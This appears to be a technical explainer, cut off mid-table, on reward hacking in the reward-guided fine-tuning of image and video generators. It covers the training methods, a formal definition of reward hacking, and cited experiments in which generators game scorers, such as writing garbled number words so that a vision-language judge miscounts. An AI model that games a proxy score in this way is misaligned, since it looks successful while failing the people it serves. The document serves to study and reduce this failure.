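# Reward hacking and shortcut solutions in reward-guided fine-tuning of image and video generators

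## How is an image or video generator fine-tuned with a reward?

An image or video generator is a neural network that turns a text prompt, and sometimes a reference image, into a picture or a clip. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images or videos, so that its outputs resemble that material. Users do not always want that resemblance. For example, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that web photographs often show objects half outside the frame, whereas most users prefer a centred subject in focus. Reward-guided fine-tuning is a later stage of training meant to bring outputs closer to what users want. A second network or a fixed rule, called the scorer or reward model, gives each output a number, and the developers adjust the generator's weights to raise that number. The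 generator before this stage is called the base model.

The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in that only partly matches what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when fine-tuning raises this score but the intended quality stays the same or gets worse. The form reward hacking takes depends on how the generator builds an image, what the scorer measures, and how the score is used to update the generator's weights.

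### From noise to image

Most current generators work by denoising. In training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and passes the mixture $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$ to the network, which learns to estimate the noise. The timestep $t$ sets the proportions. At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image, and at the last timestep, $T$, it is almost pure noise.

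Generation runs the other way. With DDIM, a common sampler that Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) use in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, it goes as follows:

1. Draw pure noise, $x_T$.
2. Pass $x_t$, the timestep and the prompt $c$ to the network, which returns an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
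3. Remove that noise to get a rough guess at the finished image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$.
4. Mix the guess with slightly less noise than before, which gives $x_{t-1}$, and return to step 2 until $t=0$.

Clark and colleagues took 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open text-to-image model. Its steps operate on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

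*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes flow matching as the dominant design in recent image and video generation. A flow-matching model learns to predict a velocity instead of the noise. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network estimates the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Sampling starts from random noise and follows the velocity back to an image by solving an ordinary differential equation, which adds no further randomness.

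### What gives the score

The simplest scorers rate only an image's visual appeal, without considering the prompt. One example is the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors and places matching pairs close together. The predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork, according to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023).

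Human-preference models learn from comparisons instead of ratings. For ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 real user prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs (the paper bears the scorer's name, *ImageReward*). The model $f$ takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(c, x_{\text{better}}) - f(c, x_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

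where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as the preferred image's score pulls ahead of the other's. On unseen prompts ImageReward picked the image that people preferred 65.1% of the time. That sounds poor until one sees that two annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. Newer models have more data behind them. *HPSv3* (2025) gives agreement of between 72.8% and 85.4% on three test sets. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a scorer on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users choose between the images of two models.

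Prompt checkers test whether the image contains what the prompt specifies. The most common is GenEval, a benchmark that runs an object detector on the image and checks counts, colours and positions. Liu and colleagues turned its counting test into a reward, $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt specifies four apples and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. For signs and posters, they used optical character recognition to read the text in the image and the reward $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}}, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn that text into the target text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is now the target's length. Object detectors and text readers are trained on images with labelled objects or transcribed words,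 not on opinions about quality.

For prompts that no such rule fits, the reward can come from a VLM judge, a vision-language model that answers questions about an image. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. The reward was the fraction of a prompt's questions that the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, answered with yes. Vision-language models can also score video. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one such scorer, VideoAlign, to rate the visual quality and motion of generated clips.

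Face-recognition networks serve where the output must show a particular person. They learn from photographs labelled by identity, and they turn a face into a vector, the face embedding, such that photographs of one person give vectors at a small angle. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, used the network ArcFace in this way. If $\phi$ is the network, $\hat{x}$ the generated face and $x$ a reference face, the score is

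$$\text{FaceSim} = \cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}), \phi(x)\big) = \frac{\phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \phi(x)}{\|\phi(\hat{x})\|\,\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way.

### Reward backpropagation

A scorer that is itself a neural network yields more than a number. It also yields a gradient: for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the score fastest. A human preference has no gradient, but a network that imitates it does, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) remarks. Reward backpropagation sends this gradient on into the generator:

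1. Draw a prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$.
2. Run the sampler until $K$ steps remain, without recording the computation.
3. Run the last $K$ steps with recording on, and decode the result into an image.
4. Compute the score, $r(x_0, c)$.
5. Trace the gradient back through the scorer, the decoder and the $K$ recorded steps, and move the weights a small distance along it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta r$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

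Three methods from 2023 differ mainly in step 3. In ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, the sampler stops at a random point between the 30th and 40th of 40 steps and predicts the finished image directly. The gradient passes back through only that prediction step. Xu and colleagues chose this late window because, when they scored such predictions during sampling, all of them scored low up to step 15, and the scores reliably separated good images from bad only from step 30 on. ReFL also keeps the original training loss alongside the reward to slow overfitting.

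Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, scores the finished image. Its first version sends the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps, which could make the gradient explode. A truncated version, which sends the gradient through only the last $K$ steps, reached higher scores for the same number of training steps, and $K=1$ used computing time most efficiently. In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues drew $K$ afresh from 0 to 50 at each update because a fixed small $K$ biases training towards short-range effects. They had also switched off the fine-tuned weights during different parts of the sampling process and found that early steps determine what the image contains and late steps determine its fine detail.

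Memory was the practical obstacle. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that recording the whole chain for a single image would take about 1 terabyte. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small matrices added to each layer, reduced this to about 500 gigabytes. Also recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them reduced it to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics processor.

This method therefore needs a differentiable scorer, such as an aesthetic predictor, a preference model or a face-recognition network. An edit distance between two strings is not differentiable, though Clark and colleagues note that developers can often find a differentiable approximation.

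### Policy-gradient fine-tuning

Policy-gradient methods come from reinforcement learning and treat the scorer as a black box. In DDPO, the 2023 method of Black and colleagues, each denoising step counts as one decision: the current noisy image is the situation, the next, slightly cleaner image is the action, and the reward arrives only at the end. The sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the next image is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and its probability $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ has an exact formula. The gradient of the expected score is then

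$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

The model generates images, and training shifts its weights so that every step on the way to a high-scoring image becomes more probable. The update does not use the gradient of $r$, so Black and colleagues could use the size of the compressed image file as a reward.

Since 2025 the usual form has been GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers first developed for language models. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as a generic loop:

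1. For one prompt, sample a group of $G$ images from the current generator.
2. Score each one, which gives $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. Convert each score into an advantage, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

4. Update the weights so that images with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so.

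Four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58 give the same advantages, so the update depends on how the images compare within the group, regardless of how good any of them is.

Step 4 also limits the incentive to change a denoising step's probability too much in one update. Let $\rho$ be the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. GRPO maximises $\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\delta, 1+\delta) A_i\big)$, averaged over steps and images, where $\text{clip}$ keeps $\rho$ within a small distance $\delta$ of 1. If $A_i$ is positive, increasing $\rho$ beyond $1+\delta$ does not increase the objective any further.

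Flow-matching models were hard to train this way because their sampling has no randomness from which to draw a varied group or compute step probabilities. In May 2025, Flow-GRPO (Liu and colleagues) and DanceGRPO (Xue and colleagues) solved this in much the same way, by replacing the ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one. The new equation adds noise at each step and corrects the velocity so that the distribution of images at every timestep stays the same. Liu and colleagues also found that 10 sampling steps are enough for collecting training images, and kept the full 40 for actual use. DanceGRPO extended the method to video and starts every member of a group from the same initial noise. Xue and colleagues report using 32 data-centre processors for flow-based image models and 64 for text-to-video.

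Policy-gradient methods need only a number from the scorer, so it can be an object counter, a text reader or a VLM judge as well as a neural preference model. They are less efficient when the scorer has a gradient, because they don't use it. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT, which uses the gradient, maximised LAION aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

A newer route also needs only scores. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, leave the sampling chain alone and go back to the ordinary training task. They generate a group of images with any sampler and convert each score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. Then they add noise to the finished images, as in the original training, and minimise

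$$w\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-w)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the velocity for the noised image, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity estimated by the generator that made the images, $v_\theta$ is the estimate from the generator being trained, and $b$ is a constant. These define $v^{+} = v_{\text{old}} + b(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$ and $v^{-} = v_{\text{old}} - b(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$. Training moves $v_\theta$ towards the velocities of high-scoring images and away from those of low-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues report a GenEval score of 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after more than 5,000.

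### Which methods are in use in 2026

ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and DDPO are no longer in use as packages, and the experiments behind them mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" since mid-2025 in work around Flow-GRPO, across images, video, speech and 3D objects. Newer variants include *OP-GRPO* (2026), which trains on samples from earlier versions of the generator. DiffusionNFT is also in current use. Ban and colleagues applied it to the text-to-image models FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts it to generators that estimate an average velocity.

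Reward backpropagation is still used, but for a narrower range of tasks. Shen and colleagues used it in 2025 to keep a face constant in video, with $K=4$ and a generator that needs only eight steps. They argue that clips made from one starting image and one prompt look so alike that comparing them within a group reveals little, whereas a face-recognition network gives each clip a reliable and differentiable score. This argument is specific to image-to-video work with faces and does not carry over to open-ended prompts, where groups vary more.

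### The common objective

Both main routes can serve the same goal, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, state compactly. With the prompt written out, it is to choose the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\, r(x_0, c) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

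The first term is the expected reward, which is the average $\mathbb{E}$ of the score $r$ over prompts $c$ and over images $x_0$ drawn from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the distribution of images that the fine-tuned generator produces for a prompt. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, uses the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ to measure how far $p_\theta$ has moved from $p_{\text{base}}$, the base model's distribution for the same prompt. The divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{base}})$ over the fine-tuned generator's images. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and large when the fine-tuned generator often produces images that the base model would almost never produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

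For a fixed scorer the best possible distribution has a known form,

$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x_0, c)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the base model produces two images equally often and their scores differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of 2.7. With $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about 22,000.

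Computing the probability of a finished image takes too much computation to be practical, so developers apply the penalty step by step. If the fine-tuned generator and the base model both take Gaussian steps of the same spread, the divergence for one step reduces to a weighted squared distance between their velocity estimates, $\|v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\text{base}}(x_t, t)\|^2$. Shen and colleagues sum this over the last $K$ steps, and Liu and colleagues sum it over the whole chain. The clipping in GRPO limits how far one update can move the generator from its latest version, but many updates can still carry it far from the base model, which the penalty discourages. The penalty is optional, and Xue and colleagues leave it out of DanceGRPO by default.

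## How can the score rise while the images get worse?

Fine-tuning often improves images at first and makes them worse later. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the score keeps rising late in training while artefacts appear and colours become oversaturated. A scorer's ratings can match people's judgements of the base model's images but no longer match them once fine-tuning has changed the images.

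### What counts as reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with the base model. They wrote for trained agents in general, but the definition carries over to image generators. Let $r$ be the score and $r_{\text{true}}$ the true reward, meaning how good the image really is for the people who want it. Nobody can compute $r_{\text{true}}$. The score counts as a proxy for it only if the two correlate over the base model's images:

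$$\text{corr}_{x_0 \sim p_{\text{base}}}\big(r,\, r_{\text{true}}\big) > 0.$$

Reward hacking occurs when a generator fine-tuned to raise $r$ has a lower average true reward than the base model. The proxy is hackable if this holds for some generator $p$ that maximises it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r_{\text{true}}] < \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}[r_{\text{true}}] \quad \text{for some } p \in \arg\max_{p'} \mathbb{E}_{p'}[r].$$

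The correlation condition excludes scores that nobody would take for a measure of quality, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, even though maximising such a score would make the images worse. He et al. restate the definition for image generators without this condition.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway ran freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five environments studied, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without restraint lowered the true reward. In a language-model task, the true reward, as measured by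 a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

The definition is narrow. If the score rises a great deal and the images improve only slightly, the score has badly overstated the gain, but this isn't reward hacking in the formal sense because the generator still beats the base model. A higher score with no change in image quality doesn't count either, though a looser use of the term would include it. The definition can also miss mode collapse, because a generator that produces one excellent picture repeatedly gets a high average if the true reward rates each image separately.

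### How a rare flaw becomes common

The KL-penalised objective shows how far a generator will go for a higher score. For one prompt, the objective is $J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$. To confirm that its optimum is $p^* = p_{\text{base}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$, solve that formula for the score, which gives $r = \beta \log(p^*/p_{\text{base}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $J(p)$ cancels $p_{\text{base}}$:

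$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $p^*$ is the optimum. For two images $x^1$ and $x^2$ the constant $Z$ drops out, as He and colleagues point out:

$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x^1)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x^1) - r(x^2)}{\beta}\right).$$

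Suppose $x^1$ is a flawed image that the base model produces 1,000 times less often than the good image $x^2$, and the scorer mistakenly scores it 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.01$, the exponential is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the flawed image becomes about 22 times more likely than the good one. With $\beta = 0.04$, the exponential is $e^{2.5}$, about 12, and the flawed image is still about 82 times less likely. The two are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.0145.

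A scorer with this fault can still be a proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Suppose the base model also produces a third, dull image as often as the good one. The dull, good and flawed images score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their true rewards are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1. The score and the true reward correlate over the base model's output because the flawed image is rare there and the good image beats the dull one on both measures.

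| | Dull | Good | Flawed | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.04$ | 7.5% | 91.4% | 1.1% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.01$ | under 0.001% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The moderate penalty gives a real improvement. The weak one gives reward hacking, with a higher score than before. This is a general pattern, which shows when one differentiates the two averages with respect to $1/\beta$:

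$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Var}_{p^*}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r_{\text{true}}]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}_{p^*}(r,\, r_{\text{true}}).$$

A variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the average score at the optimum $p^*$. Under a very strong penalty, $p^*$ is almost the base model, where a proxy correlates with the true reward by definition, so the covariance is positive. As the penalty weakens and $p^*$ moves to other images, the covariance can turn negative. Training for a limited number of updates may not reach this optimum, which is one reason stopping early helps.

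### Scores outside the training data

A scorer is most likely to make mistakes like the one in the example on images unlike those it learned from. According to He and colleagues, learned scorers are accurate only within their training data, and fine-tuning can quickly carry a generator outside it. Researchers have also measured this departure in video. The loss that trains a preference model constrains its scores on the images that annotators compared. On other images the model extrapolates, and its scores may be too high or too low. Fine-tuning makes overrated images more common and underrated ones rarer, so even a scorer whose errors average out to zero will overrate the images that a generator ends up producing.

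Rule-based scorers, such as object detectors and text readers, fail in another way. They may be perfectly accurate about the attribute they check, but nothing else in the image affects the score. In an example from He et al., a generator fine-tuned for legible text produced noisy storefronts with blurred backgrounds. Their remedy, GARDO, applies the KL penalty mainly to images on which other scorers' results conflict with those of the scorer used for training.

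### Steep scorers

A scorer can also be wrong about images that look almost the same as ones it rates correctly. Image classifiers are known to have this weakness. A change to the pixels too small for a person to see can alter the predicted class, and an image altered this way is called an adversarial example. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward backpropagation produces something similar. Where the score changes steeply with the pixels, following the gradient can raise the score a lot without visibly improving the image.

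They measure steepness by how far the score can fall within a small distance $h$ of an image, averaged over images:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < h} r(x + \epsilon) \Big].$$

Finding the exact minimum would require a search, so they take one step of length $h$ against the gradient instead. To test whether steepness correlates with gaming, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on the preference model HPSv2 and tracked $S$ during training. They used two held-out scorers, ImageReward and the preference model PickScore, as stand-ins for human preference. The correlation of $S$ with PickScore was −0.802 and with ImageReward −0.669. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because quantities that drift steadily over training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

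The remedy is to train on the flattened score, which is the lowest score in an image's neighbourhood, instead of the image's own score. Suppose one image scores 0.90 but drops to 0.70 after a slight change, while another scores 0.80 and stays there under any slight change. Ordinary training favours the first image, but training on the flattened score favours the second. When the neighbourhood's radius $h$ is small, the flattened score is approximately $r(x) - h\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$, where the second term penalizes steepness.

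Kim and Sim flatten the score in two spaces, that of images and that of the generator's weights. Each update goes as follows:

1. Generate an image $x_0(\theta)$ with the current weights $\theta$.
2. Compute the shift of the image that lowers the score fastest, $\delta_x = -h\,\nabla_x r/\|\nabla_x r\|$.
3. Compute the shift of the generator's weights that lowers the score fastest, $\delta_\theta = -h_\theta\,\nabla_\theta r/\|\nabla_\theta r\|$.
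4. Update $\theta$ to raise $r\big(x_0(\theta + \delta_\theta) + \delta_x\big)$, the score after both shifts, treating $\delta_\theta$ as a constant.

The scorer's own weights never change, so the method needs no new preference data. Kim and Sim set both radii to 0.01.

They added it to four backpropagation methods: DRaFT with $K=1$, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune, which computes gradients at about a tenth of the sampling steps. All four used HPSv2 as the training scorer. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's test prompts, with the plain method first and the flattened version second.

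| Method | HPSv2.1 (training scorer) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT, $K=1$ | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

The paper also reports ImageReward values of 0.903 for the flattened ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune. The values above come from its ablation, and its text repeats the one for DRTune.

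Flattening raised all three scores for every method, and did so again on a second prompt set, DrawBench. The size of the gains varied by generator. Adding flattening to DRTune raised ImageReward from 1.095 to 1.208 on SDXL, a larger gain than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.926 to 0.961 on FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL and DRTune without flattening slightly lowered PickScore from the base model's 22.40, to 22.37 and 22.33 respectively, and flattening raised both to 22.41. The gains also held when Kim and Sim trained on two or three scorers at once.

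It is less clear how much of this comes from preventing gaming. In the table, only AlignProp without flattening raises the training score while lowering a held-out score, and the only held-out score that falls is PickScore. ReFL and DRTune improved on every measure even without flattening. Training scores were also higher with flattening in every comparison, with the largest gain for AlignProp, which barely raised the score without it. These gains look at least partly like better optimisation, since there is no obvious reason why a method that only blocked false gains would raise the score being gamed. The two held-out scorers are also preference models and may miss the same flaws as HPSv2.

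The ablation also does not fully support the paper's claim that each shift improves every measure. For AlignProp, shifting only the image raised the training score from 25.12 to 30.98, shifting only the weights raised it to 31.56, and shifting both raised it to 32.02. For DRTune, however, either shift alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. Kim and Sim measured distance from the base model with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the features that a recognition network extracts from two sets of images, with lower values for more similar sets. Flattening reduced FID from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL but increased it from 88.82 to 92.92 for DRTune. Participants in their human study favoured the flattened versions, but there were only 17 of them, and Kim and Sim call the study supporting evidence only.

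### Small differences within a group

GRPO has a weakness of its own because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one group of three images has scores of 0.800, 0.801 and 0.802, and another has scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their standard deviations are about 0.0008 and 0.245. After the division, both groups have the same advantages, about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The first group therefore influences the weights as much as the second, even though its scores are nearly tied and the second group's differences are probably meaningful.

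If the scorer's error on a single image is around 0.01, the order in the first group is mostly chance. Random errors waste updates but largely cancel over many groups, whereas a consistent bias does not. Suppose the scorer gives 0.001 more to slightly more saturated colours. In a varied group that bias hardly matters, but among near-identical images it decides which one scores highest, and the division turns it into a full-strength push towards saturation. The danger therefore grows as training makes the images in a group more alike. He and colleagues mention Pref-GRPO, a variant that compares images in pairs to avoid such "illusory advantages" but needs considerable computation.

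Implementations commonly add a small constant to the standard deviation. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) does so to keep the advantage defined when all scores are equal. The constant also suppresses noise if it is large enough. A constant of 0.01 would reduce the first group's advantages to about ±0.09 and leave the second group's at ±1.18, whereas 0.00001 would barely change either.

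### Is reward backpropagation easier to game?

If Kim and Sim are right about steep scorers, reward backpropagation should be more vulnerable to reward hacking than policy-gradient methods, because it follows the scorer's gradient directly. Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue this explicitly. A policy-gradient method never computes the scorer's gradient. Its updates follow that gradient only on average, after the random noise in sampling has smoothed it, and clipping limits each update.

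The same paper also gives the main objection. If both methods sample with the same noise, they estimate the same gradient in expectation and differ only in how much the estimates vary. The smoothing comes from the noise in the sampling chain, so backpropagation with the same sampling noise would benefit from it too. With enough updates, either method can reach a false maximum.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran a matched comparison, though on a somewhat different task. They trained a generator that takes few sampling steps to imitate a slower one, with the similarity of the two final images as the reward. Similarity came either from CLIP alone or from four networks together. The two routes had the same reward, starting weights and training budget. FID, here measured against real images, favoured policy gradients each time:

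| Generator and reward | Policy gradient | Reward backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet-64, four networks | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, four networks | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

The second gap is smaller than the spread between the policy-gradient runs. The other three are clearer, but the backpropagation runs also sampled without noise and sent the gradient through only some of the steps, so backpropagation itself may not explain the difference. A lower FID after the same number of updates also doesn't show less reward hacking. Backpropagation can raise a score far faster, as DRaFT did compared with DDPO, so the images may differ only because it has optimized the reward further. A direct test would compare images from both methods at the same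 score.

Policy gradients do not prevent gaming. In Tighkhorshid and colleagues' own runs, the reward kept rising after quality had levelled off, and artefacts followed, so they used FID on held-out data to decide how long to train. They add that the problem starts earlier at larger scales, where training converges faster. Policy gradients also work with scorers that have no gradient, such as object checks, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that gaming is typically more severe with such checks than with preference models. Backpropagation does reach a scorer's steep regions faster and more exactly, but no comparison at equal scores shows that it produces worse images than policy gradients do.

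### Does one score for every step cause the problem?

A policy-gradient method scores only the finished image and applies that score to every denoising step. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, call this the root cause of reward hacking in policy-gradient fine-tuning. They argue that early steps work on near-noise and have little connection to the final score, while late steps can only exaggerate details. In their view, giving every step the same reward encourages shortcuts that increase the accumulated reward without improving the image.

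The probability of a whole sampling run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. DDPO's gradient therefore multiplies the score by a term for every step, since each step contributed to the probability of the image. The generator still receives only one score per image, so there is no accumulated total to exploit. The actual problem, as Tighkhorshid and colleagues note, is variance, which grows with the number of steps. Assigning credit to each step more accurately would reduce that variance and speed up training, but if the highest-scoring image is a bad one, the generator would also learn to produce it sooner.

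Yan and colleagues' experiments show a benefit from their method, SGPO, which divides sampling into three stages with different rewards. The early stage rewards moving away from the initial noise, the middle stage uses the usual score plus a term for exploration, and the late stage rewards staying close to the base model's output. The comparison was well designed because it matched the methods on aesthetic score. They trained SGPO and several rivals on Stable Diffusion 1.5 until each scored about 6.0, up from 5.51, and then compared other measures.

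| Method | Aesthetic score | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 6.004 | 95.15 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 63.31 | 0.793 | 0.643 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 74.25 | 0.723 | 0.548 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 49.36 | 0.998 | 0.653 |

SGPO performs best, but it changes several things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of using one score for all steps. DPOK, which keeps one score for all steps and adds a KL penalty, closes about 70% of the FID gap between DDPO and SGPO. SGPO's late reward also pulls the fine-tuned model towards the base model. Yan and colleagues list no FID for the base model, which suggests that they measured FID against its images. If so, the late reward directly favours a low FID. DenseReward, a baseline built to replace the single final reward with a denser signal, did better than DDPO on FID but worse on ImageReward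 and variety.

The ablation also supports this. In a separate run with PickScore as the training reward and the aesthetic score as a held-out measure, the full method raised the aesthetic score from 5.310 to 5.808. A variant that used one fixed exploration reward at every stage reached 5.674, nearly three quarters of that gain. Yan and colleagues also report that SGPO degrades somewhat late in training, which they attribute to "inevitable over-optimization of the reward".

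Reward hacking also occurs in methods that do not repeat one score across the sampling steps. DRaFT with $K=1$ trains only through the last step, yet Kim and Sim found that it raised the training score while worsening other measures and visible quality. Its PickScore on DrawBench fell slightly, from 21.02 to 20.96. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) presents a method that, like DiffusionNFT, does not treat sampling as a sequence of decisions, and it also includes techniques against reward hacking.

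Two other papers by overlapping teams give different explanations. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to scorers that fail to capture human preferences, and says only that the repeated score makes it worse. Its method trains just the middle steps, where the image has taken shape and its score is still improving. *PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) links the problem to rewards that arrive rarely and late, and its own formula keeps the final score in the reward for every step. The weaker claim, that the choice of steps affects how soon gaming begins, is plausible because late steps mostly settle fine detail. Leaving them out of training gives the generator fewer ways to add the textures and contrast that a scorer may overrate.

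## What do generators learn from aesthetic, preference and prompt-checking scorers?

The flaws that appear during fine-tuning depend heavily on the scorer. Two of the first clear reports, both from 2023, concern Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator with the LAION aesthetics predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The images improved at first, but with further training the generator began to produce very similar, high-scoring pictures.

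Black and colleagues also tried to teach the generator to count. Each prompt named a number and an animal. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, described the image, and BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, scored the description against the prompt. The generator wrote something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

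Lettering in an image can change how a vision-language model describes the rest of it, and researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness a typographic attack. Writing a rough "six" in an image is much easier for a generator than drawing six separate turtles. BERTScore compares only the prompt and the vision-language model's description, so a false description that matches the prompt scores as well as a true one. Black and colleagues give examples of the effect but do not report how often it occurred.

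Later work has added other scorers to the list. Some of the reasons in the last column below are conjectures.

| Scorer | What the generator learns | Why this raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | Artistic drawings, often nearly the same one | The top-rated training images were mostly artwork, and the prompt doesn't count |
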